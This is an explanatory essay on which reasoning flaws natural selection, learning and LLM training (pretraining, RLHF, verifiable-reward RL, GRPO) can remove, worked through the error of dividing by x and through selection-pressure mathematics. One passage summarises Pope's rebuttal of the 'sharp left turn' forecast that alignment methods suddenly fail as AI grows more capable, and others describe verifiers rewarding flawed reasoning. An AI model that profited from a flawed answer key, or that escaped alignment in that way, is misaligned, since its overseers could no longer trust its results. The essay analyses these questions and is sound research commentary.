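# Which reasoning flaws training can remove from an AI model, and which it leaves in place

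## Reasoning flaws and the processes that shape minds and models

A reasoning flaw is a recurring, unsound way of reaching conclusions, whether or not the conclusion is right. Psychologists have catalogued many such flaws in people. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time, have them too. Most of these flaws are unintended. Natural selection shaped the human brain through survival and reproduction, and developers shape a model by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on some measure.

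The processes that shape minds and models act on reasoning mainly through its results. A flaw that worsens those results tends to become rarer, at least when there is an alternative to replace it, but a flaw that does them no measurable harm can persist indefinitely. *Selection pressure* is the tendency of a process to make a trait more or less common according to the trait's effect on whatever the process scores. The question here is which flaws that pressure removes from an AI model and which it leaves in place. A harder question that depends on this one is whether training on problems with checkable answers also improves reasoning about matters that nobody can check.

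### Dividing by x

A solver who cancels an x from each side of 2x² = x gets 2x = 1 and answers x = 1/2. That is a solution, but the solver has missed the other one, x = 0. Paul's Online Notes' *Algebra Errors*, a mathematics instructor's collection of mistakes he has seen students make, treats this as the biggest mistake people make with equations of this kind.

If x·f(x) = x·g(x), then either x = 0 or f(x) = g(x). The solver's rule omits the case x = 0. Dividing by x is valid once x is known to be nonzero, so the flaw is dividing without checking.

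Dividing by zero sometimes produces an obviously false result. For example, if we start with a = b, multiply both sides by a, subtract b², factor, and divide both sides by a − b (which is zero), we get 1 = 2 a couple of lines later. But Paul's Online Notes warns that in most cases the answer will not look wrong.

Dividing both sides of an equation by x without checking whether x could be zero often still gives the right answer. If x is the length of a fence, for example, it can't be zero. *Solving a Simple Cubic Equation*, a school exercise from Illustrative Mathematics built around this error, uses the equation 9x = x³. Dividing by x leaves x² = 9, which gives −3 and 3 but misses 0, so the answer is wrong if the question asks for all the solutions but right if it asks only for the largest. Suppose zero matters in one problem out of fifty. Then a solver who always divides and never checks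 gets 98 percent of them right, and a teacher who looks only at final answers will struggle to tell this solver from a careful one.

### Flaws, gaps and slips

Ignorance and random slips also cause wrong answers, but they are distinct from reasoning flaws. A solver who has never seen a squared variable lacks knowledge, while one who normally checks for zero but forgets once, or who miscopies an 8 as a 3, has made a random slip.

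In *Repair Theory*, a study of how children get subtraction wrong, Brown and VanLehn (1980) distinguish systematic errors from slips. They call an error systematic if a definite procedure reproduces the child's wrong answers, and they call that faulty procedure a *bug*. Identifying a child's bug lets an observer predict which problems the child will miss and which digits the child will write, but slips can't be predicted this way.

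The boundary with ignorance is less clear, and on Brown and VanLehn's account many flaws begin as ignorance. A child with an incomplete subtraction procedure gets stuck when, for example, borrowing requires taking one from a zero. Where a computer program would typically halt, the child improvises a patch and carries on, and that patch can become a bug. Brown and VanLehn also relay a guess that children who borrow in every column, whether or not they need to, may have seen only examples that required borrowing. The rule "always borrow" fits those examples, so it is what machine-learning researchers call a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the training examples but is not the intended one.

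A flaw can recur without appearing every time. A later online summary of the theory, also titled *Repair Theory*, notes that students switch back and forth between bugs. Language models are normally somewhat inconsistent too, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The same model might divide by x in seven attempts out of ten and factor the equation properly in the other three. A flaw in a model is therefore best thought of as a frequency, which training can raise or lower.

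Definitions in the AI literature tend to start from the output instead. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a broad survey, defines a failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. It also includes performance that looks adequate but becomes unstable when the task changes slightly. This definition suits a survey of tests, since researchers mostly judge models by what they write. But it also covers errors that come from simple ignorance, such as a wrong date, and tests that look only at answers and never involve a zero may miss the habit of dividing without checking for zero.

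### Genes, learning and culture

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect survival or reproduction. Under these conditions, helpful variants become more common over the generations. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) summarises the standard twentieth-century account, in which mutation and recombination supply genetic variation and selection favours helpful traits.

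Natural selection is a very coarse test of reasoning. It acts on how many surviving descendants a person leaves, and that single total reflects every inference the person ever made, along with eyesight, resistance to disease and luck. Algebra is also far too recent for selection to have done much to stop people dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. At most, selection could have acted on something broader, like a readiness to reuse a move that has always worked, though it is much harder to establish whether it did.

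Genes alone do not determine human behaviour, though. In *Selection by consequences*, the psychologist Skinner (1984) described it as the joint product of natural selection, learning within a single life, and culture. He explained learning as a partial remedy for a limit of natural selection, which "prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the selecting past" (*A New Preface to Beyond Freedom and Dignity*). Through learning, the consequences of an act can strengthen or weaken it during the individual's lifetime. This feedback can arrive many times a day and can concern a single act.

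Learning, however, has the same weakness on a shorter timescale, and in the running example learning itself causes the flaw. Illustrative Mathematics explains that in earlier grades students mostly solve linear equations in one variable, where "doing the same thing to both sides" never causes trouble because moves like adding one can always be undone. So students get right answers for years using a habit that will soon become unreliable.

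What rescues the student is culture. At some point people worked out that if a product is zero then one of its factors must be zero, and schools now teach the rule under the name of the zero product property. The error itself has become teaching material: OpenStax's *8.5.4 Analyzing Errors When Solving Quadratic Equations* has a fictional Diego divide x² − 10x = 0 by x and find only 10, next to a fictional Mai who factors the equation and finds two solutions. Logic, arithmetic and experimental science are full of corrections like this one. They can do something that selection on results cannot do by itself, which is to let a person reject a method that has never yet cost them anything. One counterexample on a blackboard is enough. (Culture hands down plenty of bad reasoning too, and models learn from that as well.)

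### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. The network takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again.

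*Pretraining* sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large collection of text. After each prediction the training program computes a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the prediction went:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. If it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. *Gradient descent* then brings the loss down. For each weight the program works out the slope, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the downhill direction:

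new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Training adjusts every weight at once and repeats this over tens of trillions of tokens, by Thinking Machines' estimate. Each token contributes its own loss, so feedback is about as frequent as it could be.

The feedback measures agreement with what somebody wrote. If a forum post continues with "now divide both sides by x", the model lowers its loss by predicting that line, whether or not the step is sound. The training text may well also contain pages that correct the error. A model that predicts all of this text well has to be able to produce both careless and careful reasoning, depending on the surrounding words.

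Erden and Faltings suggest that gradient descent can be viewed as a selective force like the one in evolution, with the random initial weights supplying variation and training amplifying whatever reduces error. They add that the cycle does not repeat, because no mechanism generates new variation on top of what the network has already learned. Evolution and training also differ in what they pass on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, relays the interviewer Patel's point that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, and so comes closer to finding a way of learning than to storing knowledge. Pretraining stores a great deal of knowledge directly, along with the habits of the people who wrote it down. If it has a human counterpart, it looks more like absorbing a culture than inheriting a genome.

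### Learning from ratings

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually begin to fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to a much smaller set of good example answers. Next comes *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, called the *reward*, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes the two main varieties of RL by whether a trained model or a program assigns the reward.

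Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the trained judge. People compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model can then score answers that no human has seen. This is useful because human ranking is slow, expensive and inconsistent from one rater to the next, according to the course notes in Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*. The notes add that it is hard to tell which step went wrong in a long answer.

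Each complete answer gets a score that predicts how much raters would like it. A rater who knows algebra will mark down an answer that divides by x and so misses the solution x = 0, but a hurried rater may prefer its three tidy lines to six that treat zero separately.

### Learning from checkable answers

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these steps *chains of thought*. Each step goes back into the network as input, so later steps build on earlier ones. A division by x can appear as a line in this text.

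Developers train this kind of reasoning largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a *verifier* assigns the reward. In the typical case, which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a short program compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached the answer. For code, the verifier runs software tests. The verifier can also be a proof checker or another language model acting as judge. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* depends on the quality of the intermediate steps.

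Verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is then called a *verifier false positive*. The term doesn't cover a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, since an answer checker is supposed to accept right answers. Usage varies, however. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that such an answer does count as a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

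In simplified form, a round of training starts with the model making a group of attempts at the same problem, say eight, which the verifier scores. The program then computes each attempt's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the group's average. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. The widely used method that Gupta and Joshi describe also divides by the spread of the scores. A gradient step then makes the attempts with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The cycle repeats, and Lambert says it can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with one or two passes in standard fine-tuning on examples.

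Reinforcement learning (RL) looks more like Skinner's picture than any other training stage does, because behaviour varies first and consequences then select from it. Its feedback is far more frequent than natural selection's and far less frequent than pretraining's. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that pretraining computes a loss on every token, while RL often yields a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. An outcome reward applies that result to the whole attempt. Training therefore reinforces an unjustified division when the final answer is right, and penalises a careful check for zero when a later arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong. Over many attempts these accidents tend to average out, and whether training encourages the division then depends on whether attempts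 containing it score better or worse than the rest.

The same training method can have quite different effects on the habit of dividing by x. It can *remove* the habit if problems where zero matters come up often enough and some attempts handle them properly. It can *ignore* the habit if zero matters so rarely that the failures provide too little signal to change it. It can even *reward* the habit if whoever compiled the answer key also divided by x. If the key for 2x² = x lists only 1/2, for example, the verifier marks the complete answer wrong and accepts the incomplete one. A better method can also be *unreachable*. If every attempt at a problem that needs the zero divides by x, every attempt scores 0 and every advantage is 0, so training doesn't favour any attempt over the others. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem,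 in which a starting model that gives a successful attempt almost no probability may never produce one, and so never receive the signal that would teach it to.

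## How reward changes the frequency of an error

How quickly training removes a habit like dividing by x depends mainly on how often the habit appears and how much it lowers the score. Biologists had already worked out this math for inherited traits, and much of it also applies to training.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to write any change in a population's average trait as a sum of two parts:

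change in average trait = covariance(fitness, trait) + average(fitness × change in trait from parent to offspring)

Fitness here means a parent's relative contribution to the next generation, with the average set to 1. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the *selection* term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. The other term, *transmission*, covers systematic differences between parents and their offspring, whatever causes them.

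If the trait is an error, a person either makes it (1) or doesn't (0), and the average is just the fraction f of people who make it. Gardner points out that the covariance equals the trait's variance times the slope of a straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. A yes-or-no trait has variance f(1 − f), and the slope is the fitness gap between people who make the error and people who don't. So:

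change in f from selection = f(1 − f) × (fitness with the error − fitness without it)

Suppose 20 percent of people have a habit that leaves them with 5 percent fewer surviving children, and every child copies its parent. One generation of selection reduces the habit's frequency from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent. Now suppose that one in a hundred children of parents without the habit picks it up anyway, through a mutation or a bad teacher. Transmission then adds back exactly what selection removed, so the habit stays at 20 percent indefinitely, even though people who have it leave fewer surviving children.

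Some biologists think the Price equation is overrated. Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank (2012) quotes in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's secret of success, which was to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but he values it as a general definition of selection. Frank also defends it, but grants that its abstract form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several generations. Today's f and fitness gap give the effect of selection on the next generation, but calculating the effect on the generation after that requires a new value for the gap.

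*The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* objects that the equation treats every relationship as a straight line even when it isn't one. Gardner replies that the slope times the variance gives the right answer however badly the line fits. The dispute hardly matters for a yes-or-no error, because a plot of fitness against the error has only two horizontal positions, and a straight line can pass exactly through the average fitness at both.

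### One form for selection and gradient descent

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from Price's identity and arrives at a form that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

The parameters are an organism's traits or a network's weights. The *force* is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, so it points towards improvement. The *metric* sets how far a given force moves each parameter. *Bias* is movement that doesn't come from the current slope, such as the momentum in many optimisers, which carries part of the last step into the next. *Noise* is random movement, like the error from estimating a slope on a small sample of data.

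In natural selection, the metric is the variation present in the population. A trait that doesn't vary won't change, however strong the force on it. In plain gradient descent, the metric is a step size that the developer chooses and applies equally to every weight. Other algorithms scale the step separately for each weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, does this using recent slopes and also adds momentum.

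Frank says the law is at bottom a way of dividing a change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". It does not show that evolution and training produce similar minds or remove the same errors. Two processes can both fit the law and still behave quite differently, because their forces and metrics differ.

### The pressure on an error during training

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the weights in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Suppose an error appears in a fraction f of attempts at some set of problems. Attempts without the error succeed with probability p0, and attempts with it succeed with probability p1. The overall success rate is then:

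success rate = p0 − f(p0 − p1)

Imagine that a single dial in the model controls the error, and that the dial reads the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)). (Networks commonly produce probabilities from numbers on this kind of scale.) A small turn of the dial changes f by f(1 − f) times the size of the turn. The slope of the success rate with respect to the dial, with its sign reversed, is therefore:

pressure against the error = f(1 − f)(p0 − p1)

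This is the selection term of the Price equation with success rates in place of fitness. It can also be derived from the advantage. An attempt containing the error scores (1 − f)(p0 − p1) below the average attempt. The negative of this shortfall is the error's *conditional advantage*, and multiplying it by f gives the error's contribution to the update. Gupta and Joshi survey controlled experiments in which the same product applied when a verifier mistakenly rewarded an error.

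| Fraction of attempts with the error (f) | Loss of success (p0 − p1) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | about 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | about 0.0005 |

Training puts 160 times as much pressure on a common error that greatly reduces reward as on one that reduces reward equally but appears once in a thousand attempts. It also puts little pressure on a common error that barely reduces reward. In the last row, nearly every attempt contains the error, so training has very few attempts without it to reinforce. For a given loss of reward, the pressure is greatest when half the attempts contain the error.

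Suppose a model divides by x in seven attempts out of ten, zero matters in one problem out of fifty, and careful attempts always succeed. Dividing by x then lowers the success rate by 0.02, and the pressure against the habit is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.004. If the answer key also omits zero, attempts that divide by x succeed more often than careful ones on the affected problems (p1 exceeds p0), and the same formula gives a pressure in favour of the habit.

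The change in an error's frequency differs from the pressure on the dial, and here the comparison with natural selection starts to fail. Evolutionary theorists often use the *replicator equation*, in which a type's share of the population changes by that share times the type's advantage over the average. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) both point out that ordinary gradient steps on this kind of dial do not follow that equation, because converting a change in the dial into a change in frequency multiplies by f(1 − f) a second time. For a choice between two actions, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives an average change in frequency proportional to f²(1 − f)² times the difference in payoff.

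The extra factor makes rare errors much harder to eliminate. Under selection, an error with a fixed relative disadvantage takes about as many generations to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent as from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Under plain policy gradient with a single parameter and a fixed step size, the second fall takes more than nine times as many steps as the first. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* notes that a *natural gradient*, which Frank describes as a gradient with a different metric, would restore the replicator equation.

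Habits in a real model share weights, so an update that improves performance on one kind of problem can raise or lower the frequency of an error on another kind, even where that error made no difference to the score. The formula leaves out these side effects, which could be larger than the direct pressure. It is therefore more useful for judging where direct pressure will be strong or weak than for predicting how a particular model will behave.

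### GRPO step by step

The widely used method that divides advantages by the spread of the scores is *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on checkable reasoning. Once the verifier has scored a group of attempts, often eight or sixteen, the program computes:

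advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. In the earlier example, with six of eight attempts right, it is 0.43, so dividing by it changes the advantages from +0.25 and −0.75 to about +0.58 and −1.73. The program assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt, then takes a gradient step, with limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

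Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong scores, an update follows the direction from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With eight attempts, this multiplier is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when seven are right. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, it is zero and there is no update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its multiplier is the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.25 when four are right and 0.11 when seven are right.

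The simple formula needs only one change:

pressure with GRPO = f(1 − f)(p0 − p1) / standard deviation of the scores

This follows from the advantages that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives for sound and unsound reasoning when groups are large. The paper uses this derivation to argue that training on answers alone favours sound reasoning. Its proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning does (p0 > p1 in the notation here). That is plausible on average, but for a single habit on a particular set of problems it can be false, or true by a negligible margin, and the theorem cannot be used to check which is the case.

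If attempts without the error succeed 90 percent of the time, the first three pressures in the table rise to roughly 0.2, 0.0017 and 0.005. Each is about three times its value in the table, so the pressures on the rare error and on the error that barely lowers the success rate are still much weaker than the first.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can have a larger effect when the error is the only thing the model still gets wrong. If p0 is 1 and an error in one attempt per thousand halves the chance of success, the standard deviation is very small, and dividing by it multiplies the pressure by about 45. An effect this large requires a very large group. In a group of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so the division multiplies an advantage by three at most. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same limit by calculating that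 skipping the division shrinks the advantage by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight, and by up to ten in groups of 64 to 128.

Small groups also seldom contain a rare error at all. The chance that at least one of eight attempts shows a one-in-a-thousand error is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent. Roughly 124 groups in every 125 therefore hold no example of the error to penalise. A run with 100,000 groups would still meet it in about 800 of them, so the signal is not zero, but it has to stand out against the accidents of all the other groups. (Population geneticists describe a similar limit, the *drift barrier*, below which chance outweighs selection.)

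Many groups produce no update because their attempts are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick found that this would be true of 44 percent of groups of eight in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. They also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to come within 5 percent of what an unlimited group would give. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, while one that it solves 5 percent of the time needs 69.

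Mixed groups also introduce a distortion. On a problem the model gets right 95 percent of the time, a mixed group of eight has at least one failure, so its mean is at most 87.5 percent. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the penalty for a wrong attempt is therefore at most 0.875, instead of the 0.95 it would be against the true average, and a right attempt gains too much. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division rescales this kind of bias without removing it. For rare errors on easy problems, the penalty shrinks only modestly, and the scarcity of mixed groups matters far more.

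### Where the comparison with evolution breaks

Natural selection depends on how an organism's whole life turns out, but it passes on only genes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the best-known argument against reasoning from evolution to AI, and it starts from what is lost when only genes are passed on. The paper responds to a forecast that AI systems will suddenly become far more general just as the methods for keeping them aligned with human aims stop working. Supporters of the forecast often point to human history, in which abilities changed little for a very long time and then grew rapidly.

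Pope explains that takeoff by a peculiarity of evolution. Everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the species' genes carries over. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Once people could pass on some of their learning through culture, the pace of genetic change no longer limited progress. Even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

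Pope argues that AI training has no such waste to recover. Developers train one large network, and gradient descent directly edits the weights that produce its behavior. They don't evolve a learning procedure, let it learn for a billion steps, then delete the result and keep only a small change to the procedure. Pope compares the evolutionary argument to worrying that cars will explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps. A disaster with a specific cause is no evidence about cases where that cause is absent.

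This is a strong point about that forecast. Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research, but this would happen through a different mechanism that people would have to study directly.

Pope's objection does not affect the Price-style arithmetic, which needs only variants, scores and a rule that favours higher scores, and makes no prediction about sudden jumps. Reinforcement learning also has a small version of the waste Pope describes. Partway through a long attempt, a model may write a correction after a method fails, and that correction guides the rest of the attempt. The model does not carry that text into its next problem, and an outcome reward passes on only a score. The difference Pope describes still mostly holds, because the update changes the same weights that produced the correction and can make similar corrections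 more likely.

The objection does show that a bias that evolution left in people is weak evidence that training will leave the same bias in a model, because evolution and training select for different things and draw on different data. The model may well have the bias anyway, because it was trained on so much human writing.

### How much information each process receives

One rough way to compare the processes is to count *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have sixteen children, only two of whom survive to reproduce. Selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which provides at most three bits.

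Actual gains are probably much smaller. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates Worden's 1995 result that selection pressure limits how fast the genetic information expressed in some part of an organism can grow, and puts the limit at "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation". *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit, proportional to the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies. This limit can be far higher than Worden's, partly because it covers all of selection's effects on the mix of genotypes across a population. Neither limit converts easily into bits per human reasoning error.

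Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. Picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) therefore estimates that a well-trained model gains perhaps 3 bits from each token in pretraining. It estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems, and less than 1 bit per million on tasks that take a million tokens. A pass-or-fail score provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.29 bits when it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

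Thinking Machines calculated that the scores used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contained at most 5.3 million bits of information, one for each attempt. Its experiments on other models are consistent with the idea that so little information can be stored in few weights. When it trained models on mathematics with rewards, adjusting even the smallest add-on sets of weights worked as well as training the whole network. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small add-ons did worse than training the whole network.

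These counts are upper limits, and they may overstate the useful signal from pretraining in particular. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a related method in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token that a student model writes. It warns that counting tokens can greatly overstate the useful signal, because feedback on neighbouring tokens may change the weights in nearly the same way, and feedback on other tokens changes them in ways that don't recur from one attempt to the next.

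The bits in a reward are also more relevant to the task than the bits in text. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) observes that in reinforcement learning the relevant information is entirely in the reward, separate from the noise in the text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar argument, that most of what a model learns from a page in pretraining is irrelevant to a given task, while a reward concerns only the task. That would explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well. The post presents this explanation as speculation, but it accounts for a result that is the opposite of what counting bits alone would predict.

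The score gives even less information about any single error, because it reflects the division by x, the arithmetic, the choice of method and the formatting of the answer all at once. It gives information about the division only to the extent that dividing changes the chance of a right answer. On the forty-nine problems out of fifty where the possibility that x is zero doesn't affect the answer, it gives no information about the division, however many attempts the model makes.

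## Errors too rare or too cheap to be removed

Errors that rarely occur, or that do almost no damage when they do, face very little selection pressure. Biologists can estimate how harmful an error must be for natural selection to act on it. Training has no equally exact threshold, but experiments on neural networks show a similar pattern. The best-studied example is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human but has a blind spot that several attempts at repair have failed to remove.

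### The drift barrier

A harmful gene variant can spread by chance because its carriers happen to have large families, and a helpful one can vanish because its carriers die in an accident. Biologists call these chance changes *genetic drift*. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than ten thousand to come out lopsided. Biologists measure it using the *effective population size*, Ne, the size of an idealised, freely mixing population that would drift as much as the real one.

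The *selection coefficient*, s, measures the other side of the contest. It is the fraction by which a variant changes its carriers' expected number of surviving offspring. Bénitière, Duret and Necsulea (2024), in *GTDrift*, state the standard rule that a variant behaves as if it were neutral when

Ne × s < 1 (ignoring the sign of s)

This limit is the drift barrier. Natural selection cannot reliably remove a variant whose harm falls below it, no matter how much time passes. The transition is gradual, and biologists call variants near the limit *nearly neutral*.

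There are about 8 billion people, but *Is there still evolution in the human population?* reports estimates of the human effective population size that run from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. A formula that Bénitière and colleagues use gives a figure inside that range. It divides a species' neutral genetic diversity by four times its mutation rate. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one position in a thousand, and Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, give a human mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per position per generation. So:

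Ne ≈ 0.001 / (4 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 21,000

The barrier is then at s = 1/21,000, or about 0.005 percent. It would be about 0.3 percent with an Ne of 300, and about 0.0003 percent with an Ne of 300,000.

Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers an unsound habit of thought, such as assuming that ice which held yesterday will hold today, and the habit kills one carrier in 100,000 before they have children. Ne × s is then about 0.2, so natural selection acts on the variant much as it would if the habit were harmless. In a single line of descent, a flaw at the barrier kills one ancestor in about 21,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is one death in half a million years, which is longer than our species has existed.

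Flaws above the barrier can still last a very long time. If the habit kills one carrier in 1,000, Ne × s is about 21 and selection does act on it, but reducing the habit from 10 percent of people to 1 percent takes about 2,400 generations, or 60,000 years. And genes seldom install a complete habit. A variant that makes this habit only one percentage point more common bears only a hundredth of its cost, which puts the variant back below the barrier. (Selection can still shift the habit a little through many such variants at once, because their small effects add up.)

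Nobody knows the selection coefficient of any particular habit of thought, so biologists have tested the idea on other traits, mainly the mutation rate. Mutations that affect an organism do more harm than good on average, so selection should favour accurate copying of DNA. If drift limits how accurate copying can become, species with larger effective populations should copy more accurately. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary by three orders of magnitude across the tree of life and tend to be lower in species with larger effective populations. Beichman and colleagues note that humans acquire two to four times as many mutations per DNA position per generation as mice, which have a much larger effective population. They also describe a study by Bergeron and colleagues that measured mutation rates in families from 68 vertebrate species and found the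 same relationship.

De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, agree that drift fits the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but they doubt that it explains differences among vertebrates, where Ne varies much less. They found that mutation rates per generation stay within about one order of magnitude across all animals, even though generation times differ by three orders. They discuss one possible reason, proposed by Zhu and colleagues. A gene variant that adds mutations every year does more harm in a long-lived species. Long-lived species also tend to have small effective populations, so stronger selection against such variants could offset the stronger drift.

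*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates the barrier for a range of species and finds that the observed mutation rate is above it in every one, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast. If those estimates are right, something other than drift is keeping mutation rates up. One candidate is the energy that accurate copying uses, though Beichman and colleagues judge that this explains little of the variation in mutation rates outside viruses. This argument about what sets mutation rates does not undermine the rule that chance outweighs selection when Ne × s is small, which follows from the mathematics of random sampling.

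### Skills learned in order of use

Training also involves chance, since each update uses a small random sample of text or of the model's attempts at a task. Developers can average out much of this noise with larger samples or longer runs. The length of training and the size of the network are more important limits, because correcting a rare error often means learning something extra, which uses examples and weights that could go to more common problems.

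*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models this competition mathematically to explain why a network's loss falls so predictably as developers add weights or data. The loss usually follows a *power law*, which means that each tenfold increase in size shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same factor.

The model assumes that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which Michaud and colleagues call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and the network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the model assumes that the frequency with which quanta are needed itself follows a power law. If k is a quantum's place in the ranking and α is a positive constant, then:

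frequency of quantum k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

If every quantum saves the same amount of loss each time it is used, a network that has learned the first n of them still has to make up for all the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives:

loss that could still be removed ∝ 1 / n^α

With α at 0.4, for example, predicting text requires the hundredth quantum about 630 times less often than the first. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many, and the removable loss falls by 60 percent. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, ten times as much data lets it learn only about five times as many, because each new quantum is rarer than the last.

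On this account, a flaw survives if the model needs the skill that would correct it too rarely to learn it before running out of data or weights. For example, a model might learn to divide both sides of an equation by x, which it needs to do often, but not to check first whether x is zero.

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of strings of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits of each string indicate which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 digits, which the network isn't told, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Knowing one subtask's positions doesn't help with finding another's. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, with the most common appearing about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

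Small networks behaved roughly as the model predicted. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came approximately in order of subtask frequency, and together they added up to a smooth power law. Each subtask required a rough minimum amount of data and a rough minimum network size to be learned at all. The order was less regular when the team varied network size, perhaps because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

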